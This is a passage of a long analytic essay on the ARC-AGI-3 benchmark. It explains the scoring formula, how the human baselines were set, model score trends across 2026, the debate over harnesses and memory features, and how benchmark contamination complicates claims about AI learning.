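The maximum stops one unusually short solution from dominating a game's score. Without it, a system that needs two actions where people need 20 would score 10,000 per cent. *ARC-AGI-3* is inconsistent about the maximum. Its text gives 115 per cent, but its printed formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows about 132 per cent. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, set the maximum at 115 per cent. A system reaches that with about 7 per cent fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer does not raise its score.

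### From levels to a final score

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, and each level's weight is its number. *ARC-AGI-3* illustrates this with five levels, but since the games have at least six, the invented example below uses six:

| Level | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (limited from 1.56) | 1 | 1.15 |
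| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 60 | Not finished | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 7.71 and the weights add up to 21, so the game's score is 7.71 ÷ 21, or about 37 per cent. If the test only counted finished levels, this system would score 83 per cent. Later levels have larger weights because they depend less on luck and require the player to understand more of the game.

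A second limit caps the score for a whole game at the combined weight of the levels the system finished, divided by the total weight of all its levels. A system that finishes five of six levels can score at most 15 ÷ 21, or 71 per cent, however well it played them. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

ARC Prize says a benchmark score of 100 per cent means that a system matched or beat the human baseline on every level, but its rules are slightly more forgiving. A system that earns 1.15 on each of the first five levels can take about 26 per cent more actions than people on the sixth and still score 100 per cent for the game. Lower scores are harder to interpret because very different results can produce the same score. A system scores 50 per cent if it finishes every level with about 1.4 times the human number of actions, but also if it matches people on half of the games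 and never finishes a level in the others. Readers need the scores for individual games to tell a slightly inefficient learner from one with large gaps.

*ARC-AGI-3* also describes a cut-off for official runs. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the system in the 100-action example would stop at 50 and score nothing. The levels come in order, so a system stopped on one also loses all the later ones. ARC Prize calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly is worth at most 4 per cent. But a system that needed 60 actions to finish a first level that takes people ten, and then matched people on the other five levels, would score 95 per cent without the cut-off and zero with it. Few systems are likely to learn so unevenly, but the cut-off penalises a slow start far more than the scoring formula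 alone does.

### Who sets the human standard?

ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Sessions lasted 90 minutes and paid between $115 and $140, plus $5 for each game solved. People had one attempt at each game. Staff asked them to stop playing a game after 20 minutes and made them stop after 30.

About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of them independently finished every level. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. When there are two middle counts, ARC Prize uses the higher one, so the baseline is the third-lowest count whether four or five people complete the level.

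At launch, the baseline was the second-best human player's performance, and no level could score more than 100 per cent. ARC Prize changed both rules within a month. On at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, so a lucky player could set a baseline that others couldn't match through skill alone. Under the old limit, one poor level would also keep a system's overall score below 100 per cent, even if it had easily beaten people on all the others.

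ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This is true of people as a group, in that at least one person solved each game, but individuals did much less well. ARC Prize released records of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players solved the whole game in 145 of them (42 per cent). All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

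The baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level, so it is more demanding than the phrase "median human" suggests. On the last level of bp35, the baseline comes from two of 14 people, and last levels have the most weight. A system that scores 60 per cent falls short of ARC Prize's standard but has probably done better than a typical tester.

The 48 per cent estimate may be lower than what people could achieve with more determination. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many people gave up long before the time limit. People could also earn more $5 bonuses by abandoning a hard game for an easier one. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people rushed from game to game, but the remaining scores probably still reflect patience as well as ability.

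### From 0.5 to 81 per cent

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four models listed, with 0.50 per cent. Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results on the semi-private games without provider-specific settings. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December figure from the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score | What the model could keep between moves |
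|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Its replies |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Its moves and brief notes, until they dropped out of view |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Notes it chose to keep for the whole game |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Notes it chose to keep for the whole game |

These scores aren't all directly comparable. One reason is that the baseline and maximum changed soon after the launch, which ARC Prize says raised scores by about half a percentage point. That increase is trivial for a model scoring 60 per cent, but as large as Claude Opus 4.6's entire score.

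The last column shows a bigger difference. OpenAI reported in July that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most the last 42 grids fit within that limit. The sixth level of one public game takes about 50 actions, so the harness could delete the start of a level before the model reached the end.

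By September, ARC Prize had named two set-ups. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the "standard harness" lets a model keep the notes it chooses for the whole game. The other uses memory features designed by the model's provider, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with it. If both descriptions are accurate, then even in the standard harness Astra could keep notes that GPT-5.6 Sol would eventually have lost. How much changed is unclear, because TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats Sol's 7.8 per cent as a standard-harness score too.

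OpenAI raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent by turning on two memory settings, so a change of set-up can have a large effect. Such a change probably doesn't explain most of the rise to 62.7 per cent, because Claude Opus 5 had already reached 30.16 per cent by late July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That table doesn't list the harness, but around the same time ARC Prize told The Decoder that its official scores used no provider-specific settings. The models clearly improved a great deal over the summer, but exactly how much is uncertain.

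The September and December scores are easier to compare because ARC Prize uses the same name for the set-up. In December, Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 per cent, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8. *Results* shows much higher scores, with 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Fable 5.2. These scores are unlabelled, but the entries for GPT-6, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match what those models scored with their providers' memory features, so the other top scores probably come from the same set-up. The 100 per cent score and the 0.50 per cent score from March come from different conditions as well as different models.

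Small gaps between models deserve little weight because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 per cent with its reasoning switched off but only 17.5 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting, so either chance strongly affects scores or a little reasoning lowers them. One game can change the total by up to about two percentage points. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is equivalent to about six whole games, which is harder to attribute to chance.

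These scores are also hard to compare with the average tester's 48 per cent, because the released human records cover the public games and the models' official scores come from the semi-private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as much harder for both people and AI, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description, but one model isn't enough to show which is right. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 per cent is even more impressive beside the human average if the semi-private games are harder, but some of its lead may come from easier games if the policy is right.

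### What counting actions leaves out

ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, with AI systems needing far more exploration than people even in games they solved. Programs that search by brute force still do. But with its provider's memory features and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize now describes the best models as following an almost binary pattern, in which a model that understands how a game works generally plays about as efficiently as people do. For such models, counting finished levels would give much the same ranking as the full formula.

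The result is strong evidence that Astra can learn these games from very little interaction. It is weaker evidence that Astra learns them twice as efficiently as people, because the testers had little reason to limit their actions. They earned $5 for each game they solved, no matter how many actions they took, and pressing a key to see what happens takes a person less than a second. Some would probably have used fewer actions if ARC Prize had paid them to. The models didn't know how they would be scored either, but they usually reason at length before each action, which tends to reduce the number they need.

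ARC Prize defines an action as anything that changes the state of the game, so it doesn't count reasoning steps or calls to tools. AlphaZero would use one action per move, however many simulations it ran first. The rule makes sense if the tester wants to know how much contact with a new environment a system needs. This matters in a laboratory or on a road, where real trials are slower or more dangerous than simulated ones. But two systems with the same score may have done very different amounts of work.

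Cost gives a rough idea of the difference. GPT-6 Astra's run in the standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but all of Astra's published runs cost more. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a tester's brain used per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent at the price of electricity. Comparing that with a model's retail price exaggerates the gap, because the retail price also has to cover chips, buildings and profit. More reasoning doesn't always cost more. Astra's run at the medium setting cost $48,090 and scored 38.6 per cent, perhaps because a model that understands less spends more turns wandering around.

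The count of actions also starts only when the game starts. Unlike Chollet's formula, ARC Prize's has no term for priors or earlier experience, and relies on the games being new. If a developer trained a model on a million similar games, the model might need very few actions in the test, and the score would not reflect any of that practice. ARC Prize tries to keep such systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect what companies do in training. Its separate competition allows systems built specially for these games. Tufa Labs won it in 2026 with 72.56 per cent, a score that doesn't account for the work of preparing the system.

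Within a game, the action count doesn't separate learning from carrying out a plan. Suppose two players each take 30 actions on a level that needs 10. One spends 20 actions finding out how the level works and then plays perfectly, while the other understands it almost at once but takes a long route. They get the same score, although the second learns faster. ARC Prize also estimates the fewest actions a player who already understood the game would need. This estimate would help to separate learning from execution, but it isn't used in the score. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize has examined replays to find out why models fail.

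The games are also narrow. ARC Prize points out that they are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and that each has a fixed goal. A good score therefore doesn't show that a system can learn when results vary by chance or when nobody has set a goal. ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and repeated this in September when GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score.

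### What ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test

In September, ARC Prize said it was considering how its next benchmark might evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build better versions of itself. Faisal reports a plan, announced in December, for ARC-AGI-4 to test the "invention gap" with tasks that would require a system to create new ideas rather than apply known ones. ARC Prize hopes to release the benchmark in the first quarter of 2027.

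An invention test will need a different kind of score. ARC-AGI-3 can count moves because its designers chose a winning position for every level in advance, and several people have already reached it. An open-ended task has no such position, so its testers would have to decide whether an idea is good and whether it is new, which depends on what the system has already seen.

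## Do tools and surrounding software count as part of the system?

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. To decide which number describes Astra, a tester first has to decide where the system ends and its equipment begins. Chess offers simpler cases. Suppose a language model wins a match in one of these ways:

- It sends every position to Stockfish and plays the move that comes back.
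- It writes its own chess engine during the match and plays the engine's moves.
- It chooses every move itself but keeps notes on its plans, which the harness shows it again before each move.

Whether a win shows the model's own ability depends on which rule the tester adopts:

| Rule | Calls Stockfish | Writes an engine | Keeps notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage rule: outside software may store and return the model's work but may not choose moves | No | No | Yes |
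| Authorship rule: anything the model makes during the test counts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deployment rule: anything the model's users will also have counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The storage rule suits a tester who wants to know how well the model itself plays chess, because a note the model wrote ten moves ago is still the model's work. However, the notes must start blank. In Agno's *arc agi arcade*, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when it started without notes, and 96.42 per cent when it started with notes from GPT-5.6. The higher score depends on play that Gemini never did, so it is poor evidence of how fast Gemini learns.

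If the model writes a chess engine, the authorship rule also gives it credit, but for programming rather than for playing chess. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and nobody took this as proof that its engineers could have beaten him themselves. Even the credit for programming may be undeserved, because Stockfish's code is public and the model may have memorised parts of it. A tester can reduce this doubt by changing the rules of chess just before the match. Ordinary Stockfish would then be of little use, but a model that understands how engines work could write one for the new rules.

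The deployment rule is for someone choosing a product. If every customer gets the model with Stockfish attached, it makes sense to test the two together. But almost any model that can reliably pass messages to Stockfish would get the same result. A tester can accept the win rate as the system's skill and still deny that the system learned anything, since Stockfish would count as one of the system's priors in Chollet's formula.

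### What each harness kept

The argument over ARC-AGI-3 began in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. They puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen.

OpenAI's staff saw Sol spend a long time on each move in some of its attempts without making much progress. They traced much of this to the memory limits of the official harness. Sol could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

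OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings from its own products. One retains the private reasoning. The other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. Sol scored 38.3 per cent, up from 13.3, and produced about a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

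In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with its standard harness and with what it calls the *provider adapter*, which uses a provider's own memory features. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction.

| Set-up | What the model keeps | What it loses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official harness, July | Recent moves and brief notes | Private reasoning, oldest messages | Sol: 13.3% public, 7.8% semi-private |
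| OpenAI's harness, July | Private reasoning, summaries of older material | Details missing from the summaries | Sol: 38.3% public |
| Standard harness, September | Notes it chooses to keep for the whole game | Private reasoning that it doesn't put in its notes | Astra: 62.7% semi-private |
| Provider adapter, September | Private reasoning, summaries of older material | Details missing from the summaries | Astra: 99.9% semi-private |

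News reports often compared scores obtained under different test conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3 per cent, from the public games, with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, from the semi-private games. TNW acknowledged that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent, from the adapter, with Sol's 7.8 per cent, from ARC Prize's harness.

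Neither September harness chose any moves, so by the storage rule both of Astra's scores measure its own play. This conclusion requires some trust in OpenAI, because ARC Prize can't read the private reasoning that the adapter preserves, and the paper *ARC-AGI-3* accepts that a model could use tools behind its company's interface without testers knowing.

TNW's headline went too far in saying that the 99.9 per cent "came from a harness, not the model". Memory features such as retained reasoning and compaction only help a model keep what it has already worked out. They raised Sol's score to just 38.3 per cent, although that was on the public games.

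It is tempting to ask how many of Astra's points came from the model's reasoning and how many from the harness. ARC Prize's results show why this question has no single answer:

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Suppose a tester starts with reasoning off in the standard harness, turns reasoning up to the maximum and then switches to the adapter. Reasoning appears to add 27.5 points and the adapter 35.9. If the tester switches to the adapter first, it appears to add 61.5 points and reasoning only 1.9. The total is 63.4 points either way, and neither order is more correct. The order matters partly because a score of 96.7 leaves little room for improvement. Each figure also comes from a single run, so chance may account for some of the difference.

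With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the 61.5 points probably came from a better record of the game so far. The adapter also cut the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, by 49 per cent across the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting.

### What equal treatment means

OpenAI mainly argues that the official harness misrepresented the model. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a task, and both ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex preserve it. If a harness deletes that reasoning, it tests the model under conditions that don't occur in its training or in those products.

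A comparison with the human testers supports OpenAI's position. ARC Prize aims, under its testing policy, to use exactly the same procedure for people and AI. The interface was similar for both, and the people had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking from one move to the next. The July harness put Sol at a disadvantage by removing its reasoning after each move.

ARC Prize aims to compare different companies' models on equal terms. If each company supplies its own memory features, a higher score may reflect better features rather than a better model. The standard harness provides all the information a player needs and lets the model choose what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

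This demand is reasonable because deciding what to remember is itself an ability. In one game, Astra invented a shorthand that recorded where each control was, how long the moving parts were and the order in which to change them. A model that wrote vague notes would have done worse even if it had understood the game equally well.

Still, using the same harness for every model can put some at a disadvantage. A model that keeps its thinking private might lose much more in the standard harness than one that normally writes its thinking into its replies.

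Models also differ in how much they gain from their providers' features. In the December results Faisal reports, the adapter added about 48 points to Gemini 4 Argon's score and about 30 to GPT-6.2 Astra's. The choice of harness can change which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by about two in the scores ARC Prize lists, which probably come from adapter runs.

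In his response to OpenAI, ARC Prize co-founder Chollet rules out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder. He accepts general settings that any customer can use and that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies could be unfair, but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize has since committed to publishing both kinds of score with clear labels.

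Chollet's line excludes the most obvious kind of outside help, a harness that already contains the strategy. If only some customers can use a setting, others may be unable to repeat the test, but that doesn't affect whether the resulting play is the model's own.

The line between model and harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that AI companies will build the best general ideas from outside harnesses into their models. Its example is chain-of-thought reasoning, which outside researchers first added to GPT-3 through a harness and OpenAI later built into o1. A tester who excluded the technique as outside help for GPT-3 would have had to count it as part of the model for o1.

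### Software made for the games

ARC Prize had evidence against custom harnesses before the launch. It hired researchers to build harnesses with access to only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one called the Duke harness. In another game, bp35, it scored 0 per cent with or without it.

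The tr87 result shows that Opus could read the grid and send moves well enough to win. It had lacked a good approach to the game. The bp35 result shows that the harness didn't supply an approach that worked in every game. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses are not a useful measure of progress towards AGI. Two games are a small sample, though.

Later harnesses did much better across the public set. NVIDIA (2026) reported 100 per cent on all 25 public games for Claude Opus 5 inside AVO, a system with long-term memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA describes this as a rise from a baseline of 30 per cent, but that figure matches Opus 5's official score on the semi-private games, so the comparison may mix the two sets. Agno also reports 100 per cent on the public games for GPT-5.6 in a "warm" run, which apparently means it started with what it had learned from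 earlier play.

AVO is hard to place on either side of Chollet's line. NVIDIA first used it to speed up programs that run on graphics chips, so the underlying agent wasn't built for puzzle games. But the developers gave it game-specific tools to connect it to ARC-AGI-3.

A perfect score on the public games is weak evidence. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human players' moves. AVO shows no sign of having done anything like this, but its developers could study the games while working on it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100 per cent is stronger evidence because ARC Prize's official tests use the semi-private games.

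Some harnesses have the model write its own tool, much like the chess player that writes its own engine. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one, called Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects, then writes the game's rules as a program. It checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far and uses the program to plan its moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 98.98 per cent on the public games.

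The scoring procedure favoured Schema. Opus 4.8 played each game first. If it scored below 80, Fable 5 played the same game and the researchers kept the higher score. The second attempt would raise the average even if the second model were no better than the first. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 60 or 100 on a game, for an average of 80. Replaying every game that scores 60 and keeping the better result raises the average to 90.

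Under the authorship rule, it also matters who had the idea of writing a program. Schema's designers built that step into the harness. With PRO-LONG, a different harness, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, and Astra wrote its own tools for each game. In tu93, the game with guards and patrols, Astra began with a program for finding routes, then added programs for handling combat, predicting patrols and comparing its predictions with the actual game.

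ARC Prize describes another reason to let the model decide. Tufa Labs won a mid-year prize in the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a small model that plays by writing and running Python code. The team found that its handmade tools hurt the model's play, and that the model did better when it improvised. The winner of ARC Prize's 2026 paper award also relied on code. According to Faisal, it gives the model a complete history of the game, which the model can search with code.

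Programs that a model writes during the test count as its own work under the authorship rule, but they make it harder to compare the model with people. A program can try thousands of moves inside its copy of the game without using any real actions. ARC Prize's human testers could not run code, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. In its official tests, ARC Prize leaves tools off by default and declares any exceptions. It never allows web search, because a search could leak the private games.

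### The notebook argument

Philosophers argued over the boundary between a thinker and its tools long before language models existed. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that the mind can extend beyond the head. They say that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

Clark and Chalmers take one of their examples from the video game *Tetris*, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally in about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen in about a third of that time. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because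 it is outside the head.

Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in the notebook. Inga, whose memory works normally, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same part in Otto's life as memory does in Inga's, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as she believed it before she thought about it.

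Clark and Chalmers don't extend this to everything a person can look up. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the entries himself after accepting them as true, though they are less sure that this last condition is necessary.

The notes and private reasoning that Astra keeps during a game fit this description well. By the same standard, deleting Sol's reasoning after every move was more like damaging its memory than taking away a tool.

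Stockfish is a harder case because the model can consult it at any time and may trust it completely, but never worked out or accepted what it contains. If the extended-mind argument doesn't require this, Stockfish seems to count as part of the system too. A person born with a chess engine in their brain would be a superb player, and few people would say that someone else was choosing the moves, but that person would not have learned chess. Similarly, Stockfish can be part of the system that plays under the extended-mind argument, but the system gets no credit for acquiring the skill.

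The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can be connected to a thinking system without being part of it. A mathematician may need a pencil to finish a long calculation, but the pencil isn't doing mathematics. On this view, a harness can be essential to a score without being part of the intelligence behind it.

Disconnecting a tool doesn't settle whether it is part of the system. The model that calls Stockfish can't choose a move without it, but Inga couldn't find the museum either if an injury destroyed the part of her brain that stores the address, and we would still say that this part had belonged to her mind. Removing a component shows how much the system depends on it, which is enough to predict what will happen when a tool is missing.

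### Missing abilities that tools can hide

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that tools can make an AI system look more complete than it is. They use "capability contortions" for cases where a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. Two of their examples concern memory.

The first is the long *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Users can load an entire software project into it, and the model can answer questions as if it had learned the project. Without that text, it would have to start again. Hendrycks and colleagues add that relying on the context window takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that build up information over days or weeks.

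The second is search. Looking up facts reduces a model's errors but hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting memory of its own experiences. A database of documents can help with the first weakness, but it can't fully replace a memory that changes as the model works, which might be an added component that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

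Clark and Chalmers's argument suggests that if Otto's notebook is his memory, then a model's saved files may be its memory, and it would be wrong to call that memory missing just because it lies outside the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that external and internal memory work differently. A notebook holds only what its owner thought worth writing down, and it helps only when its owner thinks to check it. But someone who has practised a game for a week also improves in ways they never noticed and couldn't have put into words.

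A tester can check whether this difference matters for a particular model by letting it play an unfamiliar game for several hours, clearing the conversation, and bringing the model back a week later with only its notes. The tester can then include situations that the notes don't mention but that earlier play should have prepared the model for. If the model handles these as well as people who had the same practice, its notes are an adequate replacement for memory in that game. ARC-AGI-3 can't test this, because the adapter only has to preserve what Astra learned until the end of a short game.

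### Open-book and closed-book exams

Schools face a similar choice when they decide whether students can bring books into an exam. A closed-book exam tests what students can remember and use without help, while an open-book exam tests whether they can find the right material and apply it. Either can be fair, as long as everyone knows the conditions and nobody directly compares marks from the two.

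Astra's run in the standard harness was like a closed-book exam in which students may use blank paper. With the adapter, Astra could also keep all of its working. The July harness has no real equivalent in schools, because no examiner can make students forget their reasoning after every line. Calling Stockfish in a chess match is like asking the teacher to take the exam.

Examiners usually write different questions for an open-book exam, because asking for a fact from the book would test only whether students can find the page. AI testers can likewise change the task when a model has tools. If a model can use the chess engine Stockfish, testers learn almost nothing about the model from its wins, but they could still test it by asking it to explain to a beginner why a move works.

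Testers can also evaluate the same model with both the standard setup and the adapter. At the maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by 35.9 points, which is a rough measure of how much it depends on its provider's memory features in these games. The adapter score is more useful to a company that will use Astra with those features, and the standard score is more useful to one that will run it in software without them.

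## How can a tester tell learning from earlier practice?

A tester can turn off a harness's memory features, but can't undo the practice a model had before the test. Chollet's formula divides by experience, so a tester needs to know how much experience a model had to score its learning. Testers don't know this for most commercial models, because developers rarely disclose their training data. Even full disclosure might not show how much a model had practised, because it can practise for a test without seeing any of the questions.

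### Practice on look-alike tasks

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied this kind of practice in Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. They looked for *semantic duplicates*, training tasks that are worded differently from a test question but share its core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched all the data from the later stages of Olmo's training and a 1 per cent sample of the rest. They found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76 per cent of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems.

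Olmo's developers had tried to remove test questions from the data, but the usual filters look for matching strings of text. The best filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried caught 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together caught less than 1 per cent of the MBPP duplicates.

To measure how much such practice helps, the researchers then trained Olmo on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose from 66 per cent to about 87 per cent on that half, and by the same amount on the half it hadn't practised. Its score on a related test of detective stories stayed at about 28 per cent. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalisation*, because the gain covers new questions from the same test but not a similar test. The evidence that the gain doesn't extend to a similar test is weak, since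 Olmo did little better than guessing on the detective stories and a small improvement might not have shown. In programming, practice on duplicates of MBPP also raised the score on a different test, from 55 to 67 per cent.

A more realistic experiment mixed the MuSR duplicates into ordinary training data, with four duplicates of each practised question in every 10,000 examples. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unpractised questions than the same models trained without duplicates. A private test set would not have prevented this gain, because the unpractised questions were in effect a private set.

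Those duplicates imitated ones that end up in training data by accident, but a developer can also produce look-alikes on purpose. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model can write new puzzles in the style of the public ones and try to solve them. A program checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this cycle can produce millions of puzzles, so a new puzzle from the same family will probably resemble one the model has already solved.

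### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 from 2019 to 2026

ARC's coloured-grid puzzles are the best-documented case of a test that may have lost its novelty this way. Chollet's original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, had 1,000 puzzles, 800 of them public. The table shows scores on puzzles withheld from the public.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Winner of the first competition | About 20% | – |
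| 2024 | Best prize-winning entry | 53.5% | – |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 (preview) | 76–88% | – |
| November 2025 | Winner of the 2025 competition | – | 24% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-coded operations, and this approach dominated for the next three years. Language models grew much larger over the same period but did badly on the puzzles when they answered without first reasoning at length.

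Two methods changed this in 2024. In *test-time training*, a system keeps adjusting its weights during the test, using the worked examples in the puzzles it has to solve. The other method was to train a language model to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The preview of o3, one of these reasoning models, scored 76 per cent with little reasoning and 88 per cent with a lot.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) notes that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 had reportedly trained on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. This is legitimate, because ARC Prize published those puzzles so that systems could learn the core knowledge the test assumes. But the models' scores therefore reflect both learning during the test and practice before it.

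In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but puzzles that need more steps. People take about five minutes to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), competition winners lost 70 to 77 per cent of their ARC-AGI-1 score on the new puzzles, while most of the leading single models lost 40 to 63 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 26 per cent.

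In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde, the developer of a small ARC-solving network, takes the drop as a sign that models had learned to solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but not to reason in general. But harder puzzles lower anyone's score. By the survey's figures, the average person's score also fell, from 76 to 60 per cent, a loss of about a fifth, and Opus 4.6's loss was not much larger.

Within months the leading models had caught up on the second test too. In ARC Prize's results for November 2026, GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and several versions of Gemini 4 scored 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. mvakde suspects that most of the improvement came from practice on synthetic puzzles, because the gains came from the later stages of training and models without reasoning still scored in single digits on ARC-AGI-2. However, later training that improved reasoning in general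 would have produced the same pattern.

### A colour code that nobody had mentioned

A model's reasoning can give direct evidence of earlier exposure to a test. Language models receive ARC's coloured grids as rows of digits from 0 to 9. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025, the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The model's reasoning still included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the colours that ARC assigns to 3 and 6.

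*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) concludes that ARC data are well represented in Gemini. The model is unlikely to have matched two digits to their colours by luck. Even a model that knew that each digit stood for one of ten colours would guess both correctly only once in 90 tries. Gemini must have recognised the format from its training.

But it could have done so without practising. The colour code appears in public software and research papers, so someone who had read about ARC might know it without ever having solved a puzzle. The quotation also isn't evidence that any private puzzle had leaked. ARC Prize (2025) believes that exposure is helping models solve both tests, but can't tell whether this happened "incidentally or intentionally" or how many points it adds.

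### Changing a familiar problem

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested how much the familiar format helps. They replaced each digit in the puzzles with a punctuation mark (0 became an exclamation mark, for example) and changed nothing else. GPT-5.2's average score over two runs on the public evaluation puzzles fell from 79 to 65 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

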